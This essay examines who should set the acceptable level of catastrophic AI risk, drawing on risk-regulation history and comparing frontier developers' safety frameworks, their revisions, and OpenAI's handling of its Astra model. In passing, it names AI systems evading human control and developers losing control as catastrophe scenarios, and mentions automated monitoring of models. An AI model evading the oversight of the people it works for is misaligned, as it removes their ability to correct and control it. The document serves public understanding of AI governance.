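# Who sets the tolerance for catastrophic AI risk: developers, regulators, legislatures, courts or publics

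## What setting a risk tolerance involves

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system will help cause mass casualties or a loss of comparable size. People could cause such a disaster by misusing a system, for instance to build a biological weapon. A system could also cause one itself if its developers lost control of it. The concern centres on the most capable general-purpose models. The companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier AI developers.

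Legislators have begun to define "catastrophic" risk with numbers. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes damage that builds up over thousands of small frauds and, it seems, a cyberattack in which a person directs the model at every step.

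### Risk, risk tolerance and capability threshold

A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk at which an activity may go ahead, stated as the probability of a harm of a given severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an example from US aviation, where failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

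A risk tolerance needs to specify both the severity of a harm and its acceptable probability. A 1-in-100 chance of 50 deaths and a 1-in-a-million chance of 500,000 deaths have the same expected toll, half a death, but few people would regard them as equally acceptable. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

Whoever sets a risk tolerance has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much to spend on safety and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Calculation alone can't settle these questions, and institutions have reached very different answers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

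The probability of a catastrophe from frontier AI is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, so analysts have to rely on modelling and expert judgement. Developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for a risk tolerance. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

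OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks doesn't include a probability of harm. The harm a capable model leads to also depends on how many people want to misuse it, who can access it, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Google DeepMind defines its threshold for cyberattacks in terms of additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

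### Four decisions

Setting a tolerance and putting it into effect takes four decisions: choosing the level, turning it into a test that someone can apply to a model, judging whether a given model passes, and enforcing the result. Risk managers in other fields keep these decisions separate, though people often conflate them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards in treating setting criteria, applying them and deciding whether to release a model as separate steps.

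A different body can make each decision. Suppose a company wants to release a model with strong hacking skills (the figures in this example are invented). The legislature sets the level of acceptable risk by deciding that no release may add more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people.

An agency then writes the test. Its analysts estimate that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, so the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 5 in a million, since 20 × 5 in a million is 1 in 10,000. Security experts tell them that a model capable of giving that much help could complete half of the 40 tasks in a simulated attack, so the agency bans the sale of any model that completes 20 or more.

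A company hires an outside auditor to judge its model. The auditor runs a simulation, and the model completes 16 tasks and passes. If the model had failed, an agency could have asked a court to block the release.

Whoever judges compliance can undo a risk level that another body chose. Suppose the auditor allowed the model one try at each task, but a patient attacker would allow it fifty, and with fifty tries it completes 26 tasks. By the agency's estimates, a model that good raises each group's chance of success by 20 in a million. Over 20 groups, that comes to 4 in 10,000 a year, four times what the legislature allowed, even though the statute hasn't changed and the auditor may have followed every instruction.

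A test can fail to draw out what a model can do, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to keep a safety margin for this sort of error. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out.

Errors in risk estimates may also favor the company. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and that the process involves enough guesswork to make them look plausible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies divide the work among assessors. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps the attacker release it, so that neither produces the final figure.

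Whoever writes the test has similar discretion. US regulators of rocket launches once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which barely changed the permitted total. If they had kept the limit at 30 in a million but applied it to the combined risk, they would have cut the permitted total by two-thirds without changing the number. The time period also matters, because a test that counts only harm within 12 months of release will miss a biological weapon that takes three years to make.

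Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose keeping the value judgement strictly separate from the engineering. A public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions of use, and a statistical procedure then calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. They try this scheme on an automatic braking system. The division is attractive because anyone can repeat the test against the published number. But the procedure measures errors that arise within the system and leaves out deliberate attacks, so it does not cover the misuse that makes up much of catastrophic AI risk. The separation also cannot be complete, as the rocket case suggests, because deciding which harms to count is a value judgement too. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, experts whom the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together at the AI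 Action Summit said that thresholds are full of value judgements and that putting a threshold in numbers can hide this.

Poor enforcement can weaken a risk tolerance even when all the earlier work was done carefully. If the fine for selling a model that doesn't meet the tolerance is smaller than the profit from selling it, the company may sell it anyway and pay the fine.

### Explicit, implied and de facto tolerance

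A tolerance is explicit when a body has stated it and others can hold that body to it. The legislature's 1 in 10,000 and the aviation rule are both explicit.

A company that states no tolerance still acts on one. Any release carries some risk, and a company that goes ahead has accepted that risk, even if it never calculated it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's capability, the strength of its safeguards and the tolerable level of risk are linked, so that any two determine the third. A developer that releases a model of known capability with safeguards of known strength has therefore implied a tolerance, although outsiders will usually find it hard to work out. In the example, a company that knew about the 26 completed tasks and still released the model would have implied a tolerance of at least 4 in 10,000 a year, whatever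 its published policy said.

The de facto tolerance is the risk that a society actually bears, whether or not anyone chose it. It can be much larger than any single tolerance. If ten companies each stay within a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and their risks are independent, the public may face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The de facto tolerance can also rise over time. Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the models already on the market. If each new model may add a tenth to the existing risk, eight releases in a row can more than double it, even though each model passes its assessment. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. They add that developers use different baselines. Some compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model, and some with a competitor's.

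Nobody has measured the de facto tolerance for AI catastrophe, and the available figures are opinions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five of 24 risks, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safety measures. If those estimates are several times too high, the risks are still far above what an aviation or nuclear regulator would accept.

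### First word, last word and veto

Several bodies can share the decision about how much risk to tolerate. A body has the first word if it proposes the level that will stand unless someone objects, and the last word if no other body can overrule it. A veto is narrower, because its holder can stop a release or reject a proposed level but cannot set a different one.

If an agency can only veto a company's proposed tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the company might come back with 1 in 2,000, and the bargaining starts from the company's figure. Proposing first is the biggest advantage when the other side is short of staff or time, so it matters whether the agency has to object or has to consent. Koessler and colleagues mention both arrangements for a model that exceeds a risk threshold. The company's board or a regulator could have the power to veto the release, or the company could need permission from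 one of them. If an overworked agency does nothing, the model is released when the agency has a veto and held back when its permission is required.

### The candidates, and who decides now

Five kinds of body could hold some or all of these powers.

- Developers know their models best, and they also earn money from releasing them.
- Regulatory agencies are specialised public bodies that apply, and often fill in, standards which a statute leaves general.
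- Legislatures are elected and can write a level into law or delegate the choice to an agency.
- Courts can review whether a public body acted within its powers, make a company pay for harm, or order it to stop.
- Publics can express a view through referendums, surveys and mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence and give a verdict.

The 272 experts in the study assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, although they saw the public as the most exposed.

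As of December 2026, developers set the risk tolerance for frontier AI, usually without giving a number. Levy and Perl find that no major regulatory framework states how much risk is acceptable. California's law specifies a severity of harm but no probability, and it leaves each large developer to define its own thresholds. Signatories of the EU's code likewise write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. There is little sign that developers consult anyone else about these choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that OpenAI had asked the public or regulators what level of risk would be acceptable.

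Developers also write the tests in their published safety frameworks, which list the dangers they look for and what they do if they find them. According to Anterola and colleagues, developers often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The same parties do most of the judging, with some outside scrutiny. In the EU, signatories send the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, a detailed justification for each release. In the United States, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They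 build on a White House accord of September 2026, whose terms Basu (2026) summed up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Public bodies have the most power in enforcement. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. But the developer may rewrite that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

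## Expertise, accountability and consent as grounds for authority

Developers decide how much catastrophic AI risk is tolerable because nobody else has taken the decision from them. That doesn't settle whether they have the right to decide. The main argument that they don't has four steps.

1. Facts alone do not settle how much risk is acceptable.
2. The choice therefore rests on values.
3. A value choice that puts other people in danger needs their authorisation.
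4. So a private developer may not make the choice alone.

Most of the thinking behind these steps comes from disputes over nuclear reactors and toxic chemicals between the 1970s and the 1990s.

### Do facts settle how much risk is acceptable?

Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, coined "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. One of his examples is the effect of weak radiation on mice. A dose of 30 roentgens doubles their mutation rate, so if the effect is proportional to the dose, the yearly amount that regulators then allowed people to receive would raise the rate by about 0.5%. Detecting a rise that small with 95% confidence would take 8 billion mice.

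Very rare accidents raise the same difficulty. Engineers combined the failure rates of components to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking that by observation would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with only one accident expected in that time. Nor could anyone prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Estimates of AI catastrophe have both problems. They also depend on what a few malicious people choose to do, and Weinberg thought that science would always predict individuals much less well than large groups.

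These examples show that people lack facts, but not that anything would be left to decide once the facts were known. A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, separated questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Some questions about AI are of the second kind, such as how much a model helps a novice, which a laboratory trial can measure. If missing data were the whole problem, the remedy would be more research, and developers would have a good claim to decide because they are well placed to do that research.

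People can know all the facts about a risk and still disagree about whether to accept it. Suppose everyone accepts that releasing a model will add a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, and that it will also bring forward a cancer treatment by two years. One person would release it and another would not, without either being mistaken about the facts. Weinberg argued similarly that scientists could study whether a proposed supersonic airliner's exhaust would damage the ozone layer, but that whether to build the plane depended on what else the country might do with the money.

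In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that became the book *Acceptable Risk* in 1981, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that no single number can express the acceptable risk for a society. People choose between options, so a risk worth taking when the only alternative is to lose a cancer treatment may not be worth taking if a safer AI model would do nearly as well.

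The study examined three methods that seem to avoid a value judgement. The first is to leave the decision to professionals. But engineers have to decide how much protection to add, and Weinberg, who ran a nuclear laboratory, observed that their budget largely determines the amount. The second, which Fischhoff and colleagues call bootstrapping, uses the risks that society has accepted before as a guide, on the assumption that people chose them knowingly and well. The third, formal analysis, calculates the best option, but only after someone has put a value on a life and decided how much to discount harm in the distant future. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that each method favours particular interests, so choosing a method is a political decision about "who should rule and what should matter".

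### Can anyone separate the facts from the values?

If value judgments were needed only after a risk had been estimated, scientists could make the estimate and elected officials could decide whether to accept the risk. US regulators have standard terms for this division. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book, defines risk assessment as the use of evidence to estimate harm, and risk management as the weighing of possible responses in light of that estimate, costs and politics. It places the acceptability of risk under management because choosing a response "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" (chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment*).

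The same committee also found that the estimates themselves involved policy choices. The largest animal study of cancer then on record used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1%. Regulators often cared about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, so assessors had to extend a curve below the lowest dose tested. Several curves fitted the data equally well but gave very different answers at low doses. An assessor who chooses the more alarming curve is partly deciding how cautious to be. AI evaluators make a similar choice when they decide how many attempts a model gets at each task.

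The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking, follow common guidelines and record why they chose each assumption. It advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation because this would not produce better data and would make it harder for regulators to get reports on time.

Some critics thought agencies were still mixing policy with science. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment*, Belzer complained that federal agencies built so much caution into their models that nobody could easily tell serious hazards from trivial ones, and so money went to very small threats. It is reasonable to ask agencies to show which parts of their estimates are science and which are policy. A legislature that sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs to know whether the agency's estimates already include a tenfold safety margin, or the limit could be ten times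 stricter than it intended.

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a later committee of the same council doubted that such a line could keep all the values on one side. It argued that values enter before anything is measured, when someone decides what the problem is. The report's clearest example is Chester, Pennsylvania, a mostly poor and African American city that already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and several toxic waste sites. When a company proposed a soil-decontamination plant there, state officials planned to estimate the additional risk from that plant. Residents objected that this left out the pollution they already lived with, and the regional office of the federal environmental agency agreed to study the total risk.

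Both studies could have been accurate. Which one people needed depended on whether they thought it fair to add to a city's already heavy burden. AI developers that assess only marginal risk have made the same choice that Pennsylvania's officials first made. The choice is common in the industry, but that doesn't make it any more scientific.

The 1996 committee wanted specialists, officials and the people affected to work on the problem together from the start, in what the National Academies call an "analytic-deliberative process". This exposes hidden assumptions, but it takes time, and the participants may never agree, so someone still has to make the final decision.

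Values therefore shape the estimate as well as the decision, so the second step of the argument holds in a stronger form than its supporters sometimes give it. Fischhoff and colleagues took the middle position that complete separation is often impossible but that attempting it makes debates much clearer. An assessor who states an assumption at least lets others dispute it.

### Does danger to others need their authorisation?

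The claim that nobody may endanger others without their permission is too strong if taken literally. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, so nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto. Under that rule, a technology that might harm anyone on Earth would need the consent of about eight billion people.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a weaker rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Under this rule, people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, which can be overridden only when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians can accept traffic on these terms because they ride in buses and eat food that lorries deliver, and because their representatives wrote the traffic laws. Whether frontier AI meets the same standard depends on who gets the benefits and who has a say in the rules.

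A utilitarian might reply that if a release does more good than harm, it makes no difference who approved it. Attitudes to the fluoridation of drinking water, which *Understanding Risk* discusses as a dispute about rights, suggest that people often disagree. Many believe that a city may add fluoride to its water because the benefit to teeth outweighs a small risk, even though some residents object. Far fewer would let a chemical company, which does not answer to the residents as the city council does, add fluoride to the reservoir on its own initiative, even if the dose and the benefit were identical.

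Authorisation in this sense requires a decision by a body that the people at risk can question and replace, not the consent of every person. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one possible test of acceptable risk, alongside tests such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Individual consent cannot be obtained for catastrophic AI risk, so collective authorisation is the nearest substitute.

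Voting is an imperfect way to obtain consent. A vote in California cannot authorise a risk to people in Lagos, and nobody can ask future generations. Even inside one country, some groups have little influence over which dangers count. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that official definitions of risk tend to reproduce dominant views about whose interests matter. Fischhoff and colleagues note that people may have no settled preferences on new and complicated questions, and that their answers can shift with the wording. This is a reason to prefer a decision made after debate, whether in a parliament or a citizens' assembly, to a quick poll.

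### May a developer decide alone?

A developer could accept all this and say that it is already authorised. Legislatures know that companies release models at their own discretion, and in most trades a company may do what the law does not forbid. California's law also requires large developers to define their own thresholds.

This is a serious reply, but it shows less than a developer would need. California's legislature let companies set their own risk thresholds without knowing what those would be, and the companies can change them later. People outside California did not authorise anything. Where a legislature has not yet addressed a subject, its silence is poor evidence that anyone has agreed to the risk.

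Developers can also point out that delay leads to deaths if a withheld model would have helped doctors or drug researchers. In some cases, delay might lead to more deaths than release would. However, people generally have a stronger claim to be safe from a new danger than to be sold a new product. If the two losses must be weighed against each other, that is another value choice the company has no mandate to make.

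Under this conclusion, developers can still propose a level of risk and supply the evidence for it. They may also be stricter than the law, because nobody is entitled to their products. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, but they also encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds now. These positions are compatible if the companies' thresholds are provisional and a public body can replace them.

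### How much authority should experts have?

The argument against developers also counts against a panel of scientists that sets a tolerance without a mandate. Experts instead base their claim to authority on being more likely to get the answer right.

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws, agencies working under those laws produce very cautious estimates, and the estimates cause more alarm. He argued that agencies then spend heavily on the last traces of one hazard while neglecting others. He described a lawsuit over a waste dump in a New Hampshire swamp where no children played. The site was already clean enough for children to eat a little of its soil on 70 days a year, and a further $9.3 million would have raised this to 245 days.

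Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of career officials with some protection from politics and the authority to shift effort from small risks to large ones. Research on risk perception gives his proposal some support. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) warned that people who misperceive hazards are likely to misdirect their protective efforts, although they also thought that hard facts could guide policy only to a limited extent.

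The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that experts bring their own values to risk assessment. When the evidence is inconclusive, an assessor risks either calling a safe product dangerous or calling a dangerous product safe. Scientists usually wait for strong evidence before they report an effect, which is a good habit in research but favours the producer in decisions about whether to allow a product. She thought that when public safety is at stake, regulators should risk calling a safe product dangerous rather than calling a dangerous one safe.

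Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in government, found in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that US regulators and their scientific advisers negotiate over where science stops and policy begins. If she is right, a group like Breyer's would have a large say in how far its own authority reached.

Breyer's defenders can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that lay people have biases too, and that an official who must give reasons to Congress and the courts is still subject to control. Breyer also believed that institutions earn trust both by being open and by doing a difficult job well. Shrader-Frechette did not think all estimates were equally good. She wanted rival experts to produce competing assessments and debate them in public. Weinberg had favoured something similar for trans-scientific questions, because cross-examination can force scientists to admit where their knowledge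 ends.

Weinberg's comparison of American and Soviet reactors provides a little evidence on how public pressure affects safety. He noted that American reactors had more safety systems, and that until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised-water reactors had no containment shells, the structures that hold in radioactive material after an accident. Soviet engineers had considered such an accident incredible. Weinberg complained that public debate made remote dangers seem likely, but he counted the extra safety as an advantage and gave public participation some of the credit. The comparison is inconclusive because the United States also had an influential committee of reactor safety experts, which may explain the extra safety.

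Breyer's proposal suits the hazards he wrote about, which were numerous, mostly small and often well studied. Experts on AI catastrophe have no comparable record they can use to correct their judgement. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and Fry argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm. Experts therefore have a strong claim to write the tests and judge the results, but a much weaker claim to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

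### Five criteria for comparing the candidates

Fischhoff and colleagues rated decision-making methods against seven objectives, including practicality, political acceptability and how well a method helps people learn. Comparing institutions requires a somewhat different list.

- **Knowledge:** the body understands what models can do, how they could cause harm and how far to trust the estimates.
- **Accountability:** the people at risk can demand reasons, and can reverse the decision or remove those who made it.
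- **Independence from those who profit:** the body gains nothing when a risky model goes on sale.
- **Speed of revision:** the body can change a tolerance or a test soon after the evidence changes.
- **Power to enforce:** the body can stop a release, or make a breach cost more than it earns.

No candidate does well on all five criteria, partly because the criteria conflict. Knowledge conflicts with independence, for example, because the people who built a model know it best and hold most of the test results. An agency can hire them, but staff who hope to return to the industry have a reason to stay on good terms with it, which is one way an agency can be captured. If the agency does not hire them, it may have to rely on what the company chooses to disclose.

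Independence can also slow decisions, as the 1983 committee expected when it advised against a separate body for risk assessment. Accountability slows them more, since hearings, consultations and votes can take longer than the interval between two generations of models. But a tolerance that a company can loosen within weeks offers little protection when it would first block a profitable release.

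Politicians are accountable to the people at risk, but they also listen to donors and to voters who want the jobs that AI companies bring. Voters could not easily remove Breyer's group, so it would be freer from that pressure.

Companies are less candid with a body that has the power to punish them. US aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s, when pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The regulators had NASA, which could not punish pilots, collect the reports instead.

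How much each criterion matters depends on the decision. Accountability matters most for choosing the level of risk, because one group of people is deciding what another must bear. Knowledge and independence matter more for judging whether a particular model passes a test, which few voters would want to do themselves. A court may be able to enforce an order against a company without being able to write the test that the company failed.

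## Developers that set their own tolerance

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and most other frontier developers followed after an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and to hold a model back if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to explain how they had chosen the thresholds and to seek input on them from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate.

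The commitments are voluntary and let each company decide how much risk to accept. A developer can consult its government and disregard the advice without breaking its commitments.

### Who decides inside the company

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety framework, make the final decision about risk. Every three to six months, specialists draft a Risk Report on what the company's models can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release may continue. Because the report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, these two employees make a value judgement on behalf of everyone the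 models could harm.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision after the two executives have made it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models' marginal risk is low. The board could still dismiss a chief executive it disagreed with, but the policy gives it no routine veto.

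Outside experts have even less power. Anthropic must commission an external review either when a model can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for a review. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic does not have to wait for them.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, receives reports of breaches and judges whether the company has complied. Anthropic tries to offset this concentration of roles by showing unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and letting staff take complaints to an executive who does not answer to the officer.

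Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advises the company's leadership on whether to release a model. Employees first run automated tests on the model and compile the results. The group then decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and, if so, whether the planned safeguards are enough. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Leadership may reject the advice, so it could release a model that the group considered unsafe. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

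Google DeepMind also makes this decision itself. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of its "critical capability levels" needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's own governance bodies judge whether the argument succeeds.

These arrangements are weak by the standards of other dangerous industries, where a senior risk officer and internal auditors often check the executives who run the business. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, found that only Anthropic described such an officer in detail. Seven of the twelve gave internal auditors no role.

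### Thresholds without probabilities

None of these three companies states the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. Their frameworks describe dangerous capabilities, and most describe how severe a harm has to be before it counts. They set a standard for safeguards in words such as "significantly" or "sufficiently".

OpenAI has two frameworks. It wrote the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, and published it in May 2026.

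| Framework | Harm it covers | What safeguards against misuse must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | A strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
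| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | "Severe harm", with no figure | A safety case that satisfies the company's governance bodies |

Anthropic's standard in the table is a recommendation for the whole industry. The company expects to meet it for the more familiar chemical and biological weapons but says it cannot guarantee this.

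OpenAI's two definitions show that a law can change what a company counts as a catastrophe without setting a tolerance. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would fall below the threshold for severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework* but well above the threshold in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many harms below the *Framework*'s threshold.

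Companies also choose which dangers their frameworks cover. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it removed political persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies, outside the process that can hold back a release.

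The frameworks do contain some numbers, but these are capability thresholds rather than limits on risk. They help people recognise a powerful model. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's equivalent includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

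OpenAI comes closest to stating a tolerance in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then considers the safeguards, adds safety margins and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But it does not publish the probability at which it would refuse to release a model, so outsiders can't tell whether that limit is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

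The December 2025 assessment, by staff at the non-profit SaferAI, found the same gap across the industry. It scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. To get full marks for risk tolerance, a framework had to state a maximum risk, with both a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this part. Overall scores ran from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

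There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about the scores. Several of the assessors had helped write the risk management framework they used as a benchmark, and the assessors acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They graded only what companies had published, so a company with a strict internal limit would get no credit for it. The assessment also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. These limitations make little difference to the finding about tolerance, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

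Reluctance may not be the only reason for the missing numbers. The assessors calculated that a company matching its best competitor on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but some methods for estimating AI risk do not yet exist. This is a fair excuse for imprecise estimates but a weaker one for not stating a limit, because a company can say how much risk it would accept even when it cannot measure the risk well.

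The Seoul commitment to seek outside input has not filled the gap either. OpenAI says it takes feedback from academics, industry bodies and the US government where appropriate, but this feedback helps it work out which capabilities are dangerous. The assessors found no sign that OpenAI had consulted the public or regulators about how much danger to accept.

### How developers change their own rules

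Anthropic's executives propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them within five months in 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. But the largest change, in February 2026, loosened it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that unconditional promise with a set of plans and some commitments that depend on what competitors do.

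Smaller changes show that a company can resolve a conflict between its rules and its practice by changing the rules. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months, explaining that hurrying made the tests worse. It had also not designed some tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required, and it dropped the fixed margin, explaining that nobody could yet calculate one with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and few companies would have volunteered the information, but Anthropic itself decided that the rules it had broken were at fault.

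Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models shortly before first applying it. On 14 May 2025 it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered, and eight days later it put the standard into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to that danger. An independent body might well have agreed, but Anthropic did not have to consult one, so outsiders cannot know whether it changed the standard because the standard was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

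Thresholds can also become harder to apply as models approach them. In early February 2026 Anthropic said that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the existing threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It replaced the threshold two weeks later and revised the replacement in April and July. To cross the threshold under the July wording, a model must make research much faster than it would be without AI, and overall progress must also speed up. This wording suits Anthropic's aim of marking the start of runaway improvement. A critic could answer that a company should be more cautious when it can no longer tell whether its model has crossed a threshold.

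OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra, the first model it placed at its "Critical" level for hacking. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard after it already had the model.

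On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It required stronger barriers between its models and the internet, and let the Astra work that met the new requirements continue. It also extended its automated monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

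On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the company had significantly strengthened its protections.

OpenAI's response was costly, and it was probably faster than a regulator's would have been, because a regulator would first have had to learn about the test results and check them. But OpenAI wrote the new requirements, judged whether Astra met them and stood to earn money if it did. Its framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

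### Knowledge and profit

When a decision depends on knowledge only developers have, they have the strongest claim to make it. They can test a model while it is still in training, watch how it behaves inside the company and try a safeguard the same day.

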